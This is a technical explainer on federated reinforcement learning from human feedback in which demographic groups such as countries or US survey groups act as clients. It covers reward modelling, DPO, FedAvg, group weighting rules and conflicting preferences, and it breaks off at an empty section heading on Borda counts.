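# Federated reinforcement learning from human feedback with demographic groups as clients

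## Background: learning from human feedback and learning from data that stay in place

Federated reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model on people's preferences without collecting the preference data in one place. It combines two older techniques. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns people's choices between answers into a training signal for the model. Federated learning lets many holders of data train one model together while each keeps its own data. In one version, the participants are demographic groups, such as countries or age bands, and each group gives its own judgement of the model's output. Most of the hard questions arise because the groups sometimes disagree.

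### From choices to a reward

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow instructions, was trained with the usual steps of RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers. Supervised training on about 13,000 prompts produced a first policy, which is the language model seen as a rule that gives a probability to every possible answer. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser, so a modest amount of human work produces many comparisons.

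Comparisons are not yet scores. To get from one to the other, RLHF usually assumes that people choose according to a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two answers, and r is the reward, a number that measures how much people like an answer. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% probability of being preferred. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred with a probability of about 73%, and one whose reward is higher by 3 with a probability of about 95%.

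The reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt x and an answer y and outputs a reward r(x, y). Its training minimises −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), averaged over the pairs in which a person chose y₁, which pushes the rewards of chosen answers above those of rejected ones. Because the formula depends only on the difference between rewards, adding 10 to every reward changes none of the predicted choices. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting the scores until the answers written by their contractors averaged 0. Two reward models trained on the choices of two different groups therefore have no natural zero in common, which matters when their scores are added together.

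In the last stage the policy answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts probability towards the answers that scored well. OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far the policy moves in any one update. A second brake works over the whole of training. The quantity to maximise is

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy, π₀ is a frozen copy from before this stage, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities of π have moved from those of π₀. The constant β sets the price of moving. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards strange answers that happen to get high scores from a reward model that never saw anything like them in training. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

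The procedure worked well for the people who supplied the choices. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. It is cumbersome, though, with several models to train and answers to sample throughout. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut, known as DPO. They started from a known result about the objective above: for any reward r, the best policy is

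π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one and which nobody can compute in practice. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x). Now put this into the Bradley–Terry formula. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so the two Z terms are equal and cancel, and what remains is a loss that contains only the policy and its frozen copy:

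−log σ( β log[π(y₁ | x)/π₀(y₁ | x)] − β log[π(y₂ | x)/π₀(y₂ | x)] )

Training on this loss raises the probability of the chosen answer y₁ relative to the rejected y₂, most strongly for pairs the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. It requires no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as PPO in tests on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

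The two routes require different work from participants in a federated system. A participant with a reward model can simply return scores and take no part in training the policy. With DPO, the preferences are used to update the policy's parameters directly, so the participant has to train at least part of the language model.

### From scattered data to a shared model

Federated learning began with phones. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, wanted to learn from what people type and photograph without copying it to a data centre. They called the participants clients and the coordinating party the server. Their algorithm, Federated Averaging or FedAvg, repeats one cycle, called a round:

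1. The server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current parameters wₜ of the shared model.
2. Each of these clients trains its copy on its own data for a while and arrives at its own parameters wₖ.
3. The clients send their parameters back. The data stay where they are.
4. The server takes a weighted average, which becomes the new shared model: wₜ₊₁ = Σₖ (nₖ/n) · wₖ

In the last step, nₖ is the number of examples that client k holds and n is the total, so clients with more data get more weight. If only some clients take part in a round, the server can compute n from those clients alone, as *OpenFedLLM* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does for language models. If three countries hold 8,000, 1,500 and 500 comparisons, their weights are 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, whatever their populations. FedAvg's objective, Σₖ (nₖ/n) · Fₖ(w), uses the same weights, where Fₖ is the average loss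 on client k's data. Weighting by data is a convenience when the clients are phones, but when they are demographic groups it amounts to deciding how much each group's preferences count. A plain average, with weight 1/K for each of K clients, would give every group equal weight.

If each client took only a single gradient step on all its data, averaging the results would be the same as taking one step on the pooled data. FedAvg lets clients take many steps between rounds because communication is the main constraint on a phone, and McMahan and colleagues cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 this way. Whether averaging works can depend on where the models start. They trained two networks to read handwritten digits, each on its own 600 examples. The average of the two was useless when they started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same ones, it did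 clearly better on the full training set than either network alone. This is why all clients start each round from the same model, which is the first step of the loop.

The digit experiment gave both networks random samples of the same data. Real clients mostly have data from different probability distributions, which the literature calls "non-IID" data. During local training, each copy of the network then moves towards its own client's optimum, an effect called client drift, and the average of the copies can end up away from the shared optimum.

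How serious these problems are depends partly on who the clients are. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two settings. In one, the clients are phones or other devices, between a million and ten billion of them. The server reaches perhaps 50 to 5,000 in a round, 5% or more of those drop out because of flat batteries or lost connections, and a device that takes part once will probably not do so again in the same training run. In the other, the clients are institutions such as hospitals or banks, typically 2 to 100. The server can identify each one, nearly all are always available, and each can take part in every round and keep information from the previous one. A set of countries or age bands resembles the institutional setting in its number of clients, even if the underlying choices are stored on millions of phones.

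The size of language models added another difficulty, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA) removes most of it. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes the original model and learns only a small correction to some of its weight matrices. A matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns becomes W₀ + BA, where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is much smaller than d or k. For a square matrix of width 12,288, the width of GPT-3, and r = 4, the correction has about 98,000 numbers, while the full matrix has 151 million. B starts at zero, so the corrected model is initially identical to the original.

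LoRA shrank the file to store for GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. McMahan and colleagues expected phones to upload at 1 megabyte per second or less. At 1 megabyte per second, the full file takes four days to upload and the LoRA file takes 35 seconds. Ye and colleagues therefore have clients send only the LoRA parameters. They report that 100 rounds take a client one to two hours on a single graphics card.

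### Why researchers joined the two

The first motive is privacy, since a preference record shows both what a person asked and which answer they liked. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*, regard both as highly sensitive and note that European and Californian law may forbid training on them without explicit consent. Fan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FedRLHF*, give the example of a healthcare assistant. Training it in the usual way would require pooling patients' data and feedback, which could breach health-privacy rules. Keeping the records in place helps protect privacy, although model updates can also leak information.

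The other motive is to widen the range of people whose preferences train the model. OpenAI's 40 contractors were mostly English-speaking people in the United States or Southeast Asia, and to save money, usually only one of them labelled each comparison. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that this group did not represent the people who would use the model. Even within the group, two contractors agreed only about 73% of the time. To test whether the reward model carried over to new people, the team split the contractors into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the held-out group, compared with 72.4% on the groups used for training. This small drop is somewhat reassuring, but because the contractors were all recruited for the same job and worked under the same instructions, the test is weak evidence about how well the reward model would predict other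 people's preferences.

Pooling also hides disagreement. Suppose nine in ten members of one group prefer answer 1, and nine in ten members of another group of the same size prefer answer 2. Together the choices split evenly, so the best-fitting reward model gives both answers the same reward, though hardly anyone in either group thinks they are equally good. Ouyang and colleagues doubted that the average preference is always the right target, and suggested giving more weight to members of a minority when a text particularly affects that minority. To do this, a developer has to know which choices came from which group. Making each group a separate client preserves that information.

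Privacy is a stronger argument for federation than representation, which mostly depends on the privacy argument. A developer who wants a wider pool of people can recruit one and keep the groups separate by adding a column to a central database. Wu and colleagues mention OASST, an open project that collected preferences directly from a large number of users. Federation is worthwhile only where people will not hand over their records or the law stops them from doing so.

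The first proposals date from 2024. Ye and colleagues published FedDPO, a federated form of DPO, in February. In July, Wu and colleagues proposed a method in which clients jointly train a model to judge answers. The first version of FedRLHF, in which clients run the whole RLHF loop locally, appeared in December. Ye and colleagues chose DPO over PPO because a two-stage procedure is tedious to run across many clients, and restarting an unstable one takes a lot of resources.

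### Whether anyone uses it

Training language models on preferences is routine. *Jais 2* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centred open models, reports DPO on more than 200,000 pairs of answers and lists Qwen 3, Llama 4 and Phi-4 among the earlier models that used it. OpenAI offers DPO to customers who fine-tune its GPT-4.1 models, according to *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026). But as of December 2026, no developer is known to have used federated preference training for a deployed language model, though a company could do so without announcing it.

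The most closely related systems run on phones. Xu and Zhang reported in *Synthetic and federated* (2025) that every production language model in Google's keyboard, Gboard, that learns from user data uses federated learning. Google combines it with differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise so that the result depends very little on any one person. But these are small models that predict and correct typing, and they learn from text, not from choices between answers. Training large models on phones still strains the available systems, so Google uses small federated models to select realistic synthetic text and fine-tunes a large proofreading model on that text.

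Apple has a scheme that looks more like preference collection. Its server sends numerical summaries of synthetic emails to the devices of users who have opted in. Each device finds which summary is closest to a few of the user's recent emails and returns a noisy signal of the match, and Apple learns only which summaries are matched most often overall. The device chooses by resemblance to the user's mail, and nobody is asked which text they like. Apple also states that it does not train its foundation models on users' private data or interactions. Similar device feedback can still serve as a reward for reinforcement learning, and *Private Federated Learning Using Preference-Optimized Synthetic Data* proposes using it this way to improve synthetic data.

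In 2026, research on federated preference training itself was still at an early stage, with new methods being developed. Zhu, Yi and colleagues (2026) report that plain federated DPO performs severely worse when clients' preference data are non-identical, and they propose a personalised form, *FedPDPO*, to address this.

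## What it means for a demographic group to be a client

Phones and hospitals exist independently of any model training, but a demographic group becomes a client only when somebody decides who belongs to it and summarizes their preferences. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, of the University of California, Irvine, introduced the use of demographic groups as clients in *PluralLLM* (2025) and developed it further in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) and *APPA* (2026).

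Their group client is one participant that stands for many people. For each question, it holds the share of its members who choose each answer:

P(a | q, g) = n(a, q, g) / n(q, g)

Here n(q, g) is the number of members of group g who answered question q, and n(a, q, g) is the number of those who chose answer a. Pollsters often refine this by weighting respondents, so that a poll that reached too few young people still fairly represents the whole group.

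For example, Anthropic's public dataset *llm global opinions* includes a question about how much influence Germany has in the European Union.

| Client | Too much | Too little | About right | Don't know or refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greece | 86% | 4% | 10% | 0% |
| Sweden | 15% | 2% | 82% | 1% |
| Germany | 13% | 30% | 53% | 4% |

In the format of *PluralLLM*, this table becomes 12 training records, four for each country. Each record contains the question, one possible answer and the share of the group that chose that answer.

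A person, or a phone with one owner, is a much simpler client than a demographic group. One person gives one answer to a question about Germany, and ordinary preference training expects a list of such choices. A company or hospital represents many people, but it keeps a separate record for each, and they may have nothing in common except being its customers or patients. A group client's training data contain only the share of members who gave each answer. From those shares alone, nobody can regroup the members by age or find out whether the Greeks who gave one answer also tended to give another.

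### Two surveys cut into clients

Researchers have tested the idea on two collections of survey questions, both originally built to check whose opinions language models reflect. One is GlobalOpinionQA, which Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) assembled in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Of its 2,556 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as politics, religion and technology, 2,203 come from the international surveys of the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and 353 from the World Values Survey. Srewa and colleagues count 2,554 questions and treat each country as a client.

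The other collection, OpinionQA, covers only the United States. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) took 1,498 questions from 15 Pew polls, each typically with thousands of respondents, and computed what share of each of 60 demographic groups chose each answer. The clients in *APPA* are groups of this kind, defined by party or ideology, religion, income, education, region, race or sex.

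Experiments do not always use every group. *Group Preference Optimization* (2023), an earlier method that kept all the data in one place, used 22 of the US groups and 14 countries. *PluralLLM* reuses its selection for the Pew data, training on 60% of the groups and testing on the rest.

The country data have gaps and inconsistent wording. Pew asked some questions in only one country, such as one about Sweden's Moderate Party, so most clients have no answers to them. *APPA* fills such gaps with a model that predicts a group's answers, so part of a client's preferences is estimated. Another question asks whether it is more important to be tough with China over territorial disputes or to have strong economic relations with it. Malaysians chose good relations by 92% to 8%, and Filipinos by 67% to 28%. But the file lists the Philippine answers as separate options with slightly different wording,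 so a formula that compares the two rows of shares finds no overlap, even though the two countries broadly agree.

### Who would run a real one

Every client in these experiments is simulated. A program reads published survey results and treats each group as a separate participant, and each experiment in *APPA* ran on a single graphics card. This is a reasonable way to study how groups with conflicting preferences affect a model, but it provides little evidence about whether real groups would take part. The survey answers are also public, so the experiments have no private data to protect.

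Srewa and colleagues do not say who would operate a client outside the laboratory. For a country, a national statistics office or a polling institute could do it, because both already survey representative samples. A church or a party could answer for its members, though people who join a party probably differ from people who only tell a pollster that they lean towards it. Other groups, such as men or Americans who earn more than $100,000, have no organization that could answer for them.

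A polling company could survey all of these groups, but it would then hold everyone's answers in one central database. The answers could instead stay on people's phones while software adds them up by group. Then the phones are the real clients, and the groups are only categories for totaling the answers. Either way, somebody has to record who is a Protestant and who is a conservative, and many people would consider this information at least as private as their opinion of a chatbot's answer.

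### Evidence that the choice of groups matters

Organising clients by group is worthwhile only if groups judge a model's answers differently. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each participant read five answers that a language model without safety filters gave to prompts about gender, and rated each answer for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This gave 27,375 ratings across 1,761 prompt-answer pairs.

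After adjustment for the other traits, men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. Ratings differed by age only for helpfulness, which people aged 51 to 60 rated 41% lower than the youngest participants did. These percentages come from a regression for ordered ratings, so they probably describe differences in the odds of a higher rating, not differences in points on the five-point scale.

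To test whether differences in ratings carry over to trained models, Ali and colleagues fine-tuned seven models with DPO, using equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups, and scored the results with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Training on liberals' ratings gave emotional-awareness scores 4.9 percentage points higher than training on conservatives' ratings, and training on white participants' ratings gave scores 4.6 points higher than training on Black participants' ratings. Training on women's ratings reduced toxicity by 3.5 points more than training on men's.

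Conservatives and Black participants had given the original answers higher marks for emotional awareness. This presumably explains the direction of the effects, because feedback from raters who are already satisfied would change a model less. The effects are modest, and they depend on a single judge whose standard for emotional awareness may be closer to one group's than to another's. But they held across all seven models, so who supplies the feedback does seem to matter.

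In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested nine existing reward models on data from PRISM. PRISM is a collection of conversations between language models and more than 1,500 people around the world, who also scored the answers they received. A group's agreement rate is the percentage of answer pairs in which the reward model and the participant ranked the same answer first. The study covered nine traits, six of which appear here.

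| Trait that defines the groups | Gap between best- and worst-served group, in percentage points (range over nine models) | Models with a statistically significant difference (p < 0.05) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 | 8 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 to 8.4 | 9 |
| Location | 2.7 to 8.1 | 8 |
| Age | 1.0 to 5.4 | 8 |
| Education | 2.5 to 6.0 | 2 |
| Gender | 0.8 to 5.6 | 4 |

The figures for religion need some care because the gap compares the two most extreme groups, and small groups produce extreme values by chance. One model's 10.1-point gap between religions has a p-value of 0.22, so it could easily be noise. The gaps between ethnic groups are smaller but better supported. How clients are divided matters because a server with one client for men and one for women would probably miss much of the disagreement that clients defined by ethnicity or location would capture.

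*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) reports significant differences between groups in all eight reward models it covers, though the best-performing models were also fairer. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), a newer reward model scored the same answer for two versions of a prompt that differed only in a demographic detail. The model gave systematically higher scores when the prompt indicated a white or male person.

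### Hard cases

When clients are countries, nearly everyone belongs to exactly one. When clients are based on traits, one American's answer can enter seven of them, because each American has a party, a religion, an income, an education, a region, a race and a sex. Some of those clients largely duplicate each other. *APPA* (Srewa et al.) plots results for eight US groups, including Republicans and conservatives, and many people are both.

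When clients are overlapping demographic groups, their reports can completely hide differences of opinion between subgroups. Suppose 100 white men, 100 white women, 100 Black men and 100 Black women answer a yes-or-no question. All the white men and all the Black women say yes, and everyone else says no. The clients for men, women, white people and Black people each report 50% yes. The server receives four identical reports, which don't show that each combination of race and sex is unanimous.

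Making every combination of traits a client would fix this, but the groups would be too small. Seven traits with three categories each give 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. A poll of a few thousand people would average one or two respondents per combination, and a person who is the only member of a client has little privacy.

On the question about China, Indonesians favoured toughness by 51% to 49%, and the Vietnamese by 81% to 19%. In one of the two tasks in *APPA*, Srewa and colleagues reduce these shares to a ranking of the answers. Both countries then have the same ranking, so the difference between them is lost.

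The Indonesian ranking may not even be correct. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that the World Values Survey has somewhat more than 1,000 respondents per country. Even a perfectly random sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way. A pollster would need roughly 9,600 respondents to establish with 95% confidence that 51% is a majority.

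Most disagreement may lie within demographic groups rather than between them. If a share p of a group answers yes to a yes-or-no question, the variance of the answers within that group is p(1 − p). The total variance is the average of these within-group variances plus the variance of p between groups. If two groups are the same size, and 60% of one and 40% of the other say yes, the within-group part is 0.24 and the between-group part is 0.01. So 96% of the variance lies within the groups, even though their majorities give opposite answers.

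Durmus and colleagues report that about 31% of both Americans and Russians consider sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable, while 42% of Russians consider it acceptable. On this question, Russians differ more from one another than Russia differs from the United States. They acknowledge that averaging over a country is a simplification and that it is unclear how to handle dissent within one.

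Ali and colleagues measured agreement within their groups using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. For toxicity, it ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, and was 0.38 among both women and men. These values are low, so sharing a sex or a political outlook did not bring people close to a common view of what is toxic.

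A client has good reason to keep the share of its raters who chose each rating, not just the most common rating. In a further experiment, Ali and colleagues compared ways of handling disagreement between raters. Training on all the ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 on their scale, training on the average rating by 0.229, training on the majority vote by 0.158, and training only on answers on which all raters agreed by 0.039. Averaging also leaves one label per answer, so having fewer ratings to train on is probably not the main reason majority voting did worse. How the developers handled disagreement had a larger effect than whether the raters were men or women.

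Some people belong to no listed group. The latest wave of the World Values Survey covers 66 countries and regions, about a third as many as there are countries in the world. Pew's surveys add some more, but a person whose country appears in neither has no client. In OpinionQA, nearly everyone belongs to some group, but the groups may leave out a trait that matters. Srewa and colleagues do not name age or marital status among the traits for their US clients, though Santurkar and colleagues found that people over 65 and widowed people were among those whose opinions language models reflected worst.

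*PluralLLM* partly addresses the problem of groups that are not clients. Its shared model predicts the preferences of test groups, which take no part in training, from a few of their answers. A new group can therefore have its preferences predicted, but it has no influence on the language model until somebody adds it to the list of clients.

### Drawing the groups sets the vote

The server needs a rule for weighting the groups. *PluralLLM* uses FedAvg to train the model that predicts preferences, weighting each group by its number of records. *APPA* trains the language model, and its simplest rule is a plain average of the groups' scores, which gives every group the same weight.

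Suppose group A has 800 records, B has 150 and C has 50. Their populations are 10 million, 100 million and 40 million. On some question, 30% of A, 70% of B and 90% of C prefer answer 1. The combined support for answer 1 depends on the rule for combining the groups.

| Rule | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Combined support for answer 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By number of records | 80% | 15% | 5% | 39% |
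| Equal | 33% | 33% | 33% | 63% |
| Equal, after A splits into two similar halves | 50% | 25% | 25% | 55% |
| By population | 7% | 67% | 27% | 73% |

The preferences in this example are the same under every rule, but answer 1 loses under the first rule and wins under the others. Weighting by records favours A, the group that pollsters have studied most. Each record is a question paired with one possible answer, so a country that answered 200 questions with four options each has 800 records, whether the pollster interviewed a thousand people or a hundred thousand. A group could therefore raise its weight by answering more questions.

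Equal weighting removes that advantage, but it gives Iceland the same weight as India. It also rewards groups for splitting. If A splits in two, its share of the total weight rises from a third to a half. If A splits into four, support for answer 1 falls to 47% and A's preferred answer wins. Under either of the other two rules, splitting changes nothing, because the parts divide A's records or its population among them.

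Splits of this kind can happen by accident. For a question about air pollution, the GlobalOpinionQA data file has one entry for China and another for a non-national Chinese sample. India also appears twice, with a current and an old national sample. Unless someone merges these entries, a program that makes every label a client counts both countries twice on that question.

When groups overlap, weighting them equally gives more influence to people in small groups. For example, a population of 1,000 might have 500 men and 500 women, with 900 people following one religion and 100 another. If there are four clients, two for sex and two for religion, each gets a quarter of the total weight. A man of the majority religion has 1/500 of the men's quarter and 1/900 of his religion's. A man of the minority religion has 1/500 and 1/100, which gives him almost four times as much influence in total. Someone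 who wants to protect minorities may welcome this, but the amount of extra influence depends on which traits happen to be on the list, and it changes whenever somebody adds one.

Weighting by population avoids these distortions when each person belongs to exactly one client, as with countries. If every country were a client, India and China would together have more than a third of the total weight.

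## The ways in which clients' preferences can differ

A group's weight matters mainly because groups judge answers differently. Federated learning has standard terms for differences between clients' data, but researchers developed them mainly for tasks such as recognising photographs, where people usually agree on the right label. Disagreement over what counts as a good answer is only one of these differences, and it behaves differently from the others.

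### Identical and non-identical clients

Examples are independent and identically distributed (IID) when each one is drawn from the same probability distribution, regardless of the earlier draws. Randomly dividing a million comparisons among ten clients would create clients with this kind of data. Kairouz and colleagues, in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, describe sampling federated data by first drawing a client i, then drawing an example (x, y) from that client's own distribution Pᵢ(x, y). For preferences, x is a question with two answers, and y is a person's choice between them. Clients are non-identical if their distributions differ.

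Probability theory allows two ways of splitting such a distribution:

Pᵢ(x, y) = Pᵢ(x) · Pᵢ(y | x) = Pᵢ(y) · Pᵢ(x | y)

Kairouz and colleagues classify the differences between clients by which factor varies, and also include differences in the amount of data. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Kind of difference | What varies | Example with preferences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature skew (covariate shift) | Pᵢ(x) | One age band asks mostly about pensions, another mostly about exams |
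| Label skew (prior probability shift) | Pᵢ(y) | One client holds mostly approvals, another mostly complaints |
| Same label, different features (concept drift) | Pᵢ(x \| y) | The answers that people call clear are in Finnish at one client and in Portuguese at another |
| Quantity skew | Number of examples | One country has judged 2,000 pairs, another 50 |
| Same features, different label (concept shift) | Pᵢ(y \| x) | Most of one group chooses answer 1, and most of another chooses answer 2 from the same pair |

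When people compare two answers, label skew is mostly an artefact of the order of the answers, because the label only records whether the preferred one came first or second. Wu and colleagues put every pair into the training data in both orders, so each client has exactly half of each label. Label skew becomes a problem again when people rate single answers with a thumbs up or down.

Groups can also agree on the order of two answers but differ in how strongly they favour the one they prefer. If 95% of one group and 60% of another choose answer 1, Pᵢ(y | x) varies, so this is concept shift under the taxonomy, even though a model that ranks answer 1 first has the order right for both groups. Differences in how groups use a rating scale are also concept shift that leaves the order unchanged, as when one group gives five stars freely and another gives them only to perfect answers. Preference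 conflict is the narrower case in which two groups rank the same pair in opposite orders.

The assumption that data are independent can also fail. Phones usually train at night while charging, so the mix of countries taking part changes with the hour. This matters less for a few dozen demographic groups that can all take part in every round. But opinions change, so an old survey may not reflect a group's current preferences.

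### Why conflict is special

If two groups ask about different things but would judge any given pair of answers the same way, their choices follow one rule, which a single model can in principle learn. The differences may still disturb training, but they don't make its goal contradictory. Kairouz and colleagues make this point about feature skew. It also holds for the other milder kinds of difference, as long as the question and the answers determine the label.

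When groups' preferences conflict, no single model can predict all of them correctly. If two groups of equal size are each unanimous but disagree on a fraction d of all pairs, any prediction for a disputed pair is right for one group and wrong for the other. The model's average accuracy therefore cannot exceed 1 − d/2, even with more data or a larger network. For example, the limit is 90% if the groups disagree on a fifth of the pairs.

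A model can learn both Pᵢ and Pⱼ if it receives the group g along with x. Giving each client its own model has the same effect. This is why Kairouz and colleagues suggest that some form of personalisation may be essential when the same features have different labels. Sometimes the question itself contains enough information for a shared model to learn both. For example, Swedes and Greeks may like different styles but each write in their own language.

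An experiment by Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, shows the ceiling clearly. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote two answers to each of 52,000 prompts. The answers differed in level (elementary or PhD) for half the prompts and in humour for the other half. Forty simulated clients formed four groups, one for each combination of preferences on level and humour. With ten clients per group, a single reward model trained with FedAvg predicted 50.4% of choices correctly, about what random guessing would achieve. Separate models for the four groups averaged 92.2%.

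Kim and colleagues then changed the group sizes so that 30 of the 40 clients preferred elementary answers, while humour still divided the clients 20 to 20. A model that treats all clients alike can get at most 75% right on level and 50% on humour, or 62.5% overall if the two kinds of pair are equally common. The shared model reached 61.8%, close to this limit, but its accuracy was about 98% for one group and about 10% for another.

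A shared model that scores near 50% can still have learned something useful. All the clients need a model that can detect humour and reading level, and they differ only in whether they prefer more or less humour and a higher or lower reading level. Kim and colleagues call this ability "shared knowledge", and a client can build on it with a little further training.

### How experiments create difference

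Papers often use one term for all these differences. *Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (2026), which studies vision-language models, calls its clients non-IID because their images, wording and preference labels can all vary. A good result with "heterogeneous" clients may therefore reveal little about conflict between their preferences, depending on how the experimenters made the clients differ.

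Researchers usually simulate differences between clients by dividing an existing dataset unevenly. *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (2019) does this with CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 images in ten classes. It draws each client's class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random proportions that add up to one. A larger value of the parameter α makes the clients more similar. At α = 1, two random images from one client belong to the same class 55% of the time on average. At α = 100, they do so 11% of the time, close to the 10% expected if the clients were identical. However small α is, this method never makes clients' labels conflict, because a picture of a cat is labelled "cat" whichever client receives it.

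Wu and colleagues applied this method to preferences by dividing questions from 18 Reddit topics among 200 clients, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.3. The answer with more likes counted as preferred. Each question went to only one client, so no two clients could hold opposite labels for the same pair of answers. Readers interested in cooking may well like different answers from readers interested in physics, but the topic is clear from the question.

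Dividing the data by the person who made each choice may not produce clients whose preferences conflict. Wu and colleagues divided it this way for their second task, in which 53 clients judged summaries of Reddit posts. They concluded that differences in preference were not critical, because the people who labelled the data had met from time to time to reach a consensus. Kim and colleagues also used Reddit summaries, with 34 annotators as clients, and describe the differences between them as genuine. Their results fit Wu and colleagues' conclusion better. A shared model based on Google's Gemma-2B predicted 71.3% of the annotators' choices, and further training on each annotator's own choices raised this only to 71.5%. Kim and colleagues' own method reached 72.4%. The annotators may differ in ways that these models did not capture, but a benchmark is a poor test of conflict if one shared model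 predicts choices nearly as well as 34 individual ones.

Other researchers create the conflict through how they divide data among clients. Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, used Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. Their clients often hold only one of these two kinds of choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed that the two criteria conflict by training reward models on the same data and testing them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer to the safe one in 52% of cases, compared with 4% for the model trained on harmlessness and 25% for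 the model trained on both.

Assigned conflict is easy to measure but cleaner than real disagreement, because groups rarely disagree as a block. Survey groups are more realistic. When Srewa and colleagues make each country a client, all the disagreement comes from actual respondents, such as the Greeks and Swedes who differ over Germany's influence in the European Union. But the respondents were giving their opinions about the world, not choosing between two chatbot answers, and a Greek and a Swede who disagree about Germany might both like the same balanced reply.

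### Two meanings of "the average preference"

When groups conflict, a natural approach is to train on their average preference. This average can be calculated in at least two ways, which can produce different winners. Suppose three groups of equal size compare two answers.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Average | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of preferring answer 1 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.497 | Answer 2 |
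| Bradley–Terry reward of answer 1 minus that of answer 2 | +4.60 | −1.10 | −1.10 | +0.80 | Answer 1 |

The first row pools everyone's choices, and answer 2 wins narrowly. The second row uses the Bradley–Terry formula to convert each group's probability p into a reward difference, log(p/(1 − p)), and then averages the differences. Answer 1 now wins comfortably, with an average difference of 0.80, which corresponds to a preference probability of 69%.

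Under pooling, group A cannot make answer 1 win on its own, because even a unanimous group A would raise the average only to 0.50. Under averaged rewards, answer 1 wins as soon as more than 90% of group A prefers it, and small changes above that level have a large effect. If A's figure rises from 99% to 99.9%, a change of nine people in every thousand, the average reward difference nearly doubles, to +1.57. A survey cannot reliably estimate such figures. In a sample of 100 members of group A, going from 99 to 100 votes for answer 1 raises the reward from 4.60 to infinity.

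Averaging rewards also assumes that a unit of reward means the same in every group. A's members may have larger rewards because they choose more consistently, not because they care more. If their rewards should be a third as large, the average falls to −0.22 and answer 2 wins. We can't tell from comparisons alone which scale is right. The problem is worse when the client is a group, because a probability of 0.99 may come from 99 people in 100 having a mild preference, so it measures how much the group agrees and only indirectly how much its members care.

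Pooling avoids these comparisons by counting each choice once, but it ignores intensity. There is no technical reason to call either average correct. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, propose keeping the disagreement. They learn a collection of reward functions and require that, for every pair of answers, the share of functions that score an answer higher matches the share of people who prefer it. In the example, each answer would score higher under about half the functions. A system could then choose among the corresponding policies at random or show users several answers. The method needs no information about groups, so it doesn't show that one side consists of nearly all of A.

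### Pooled training as a Borda count

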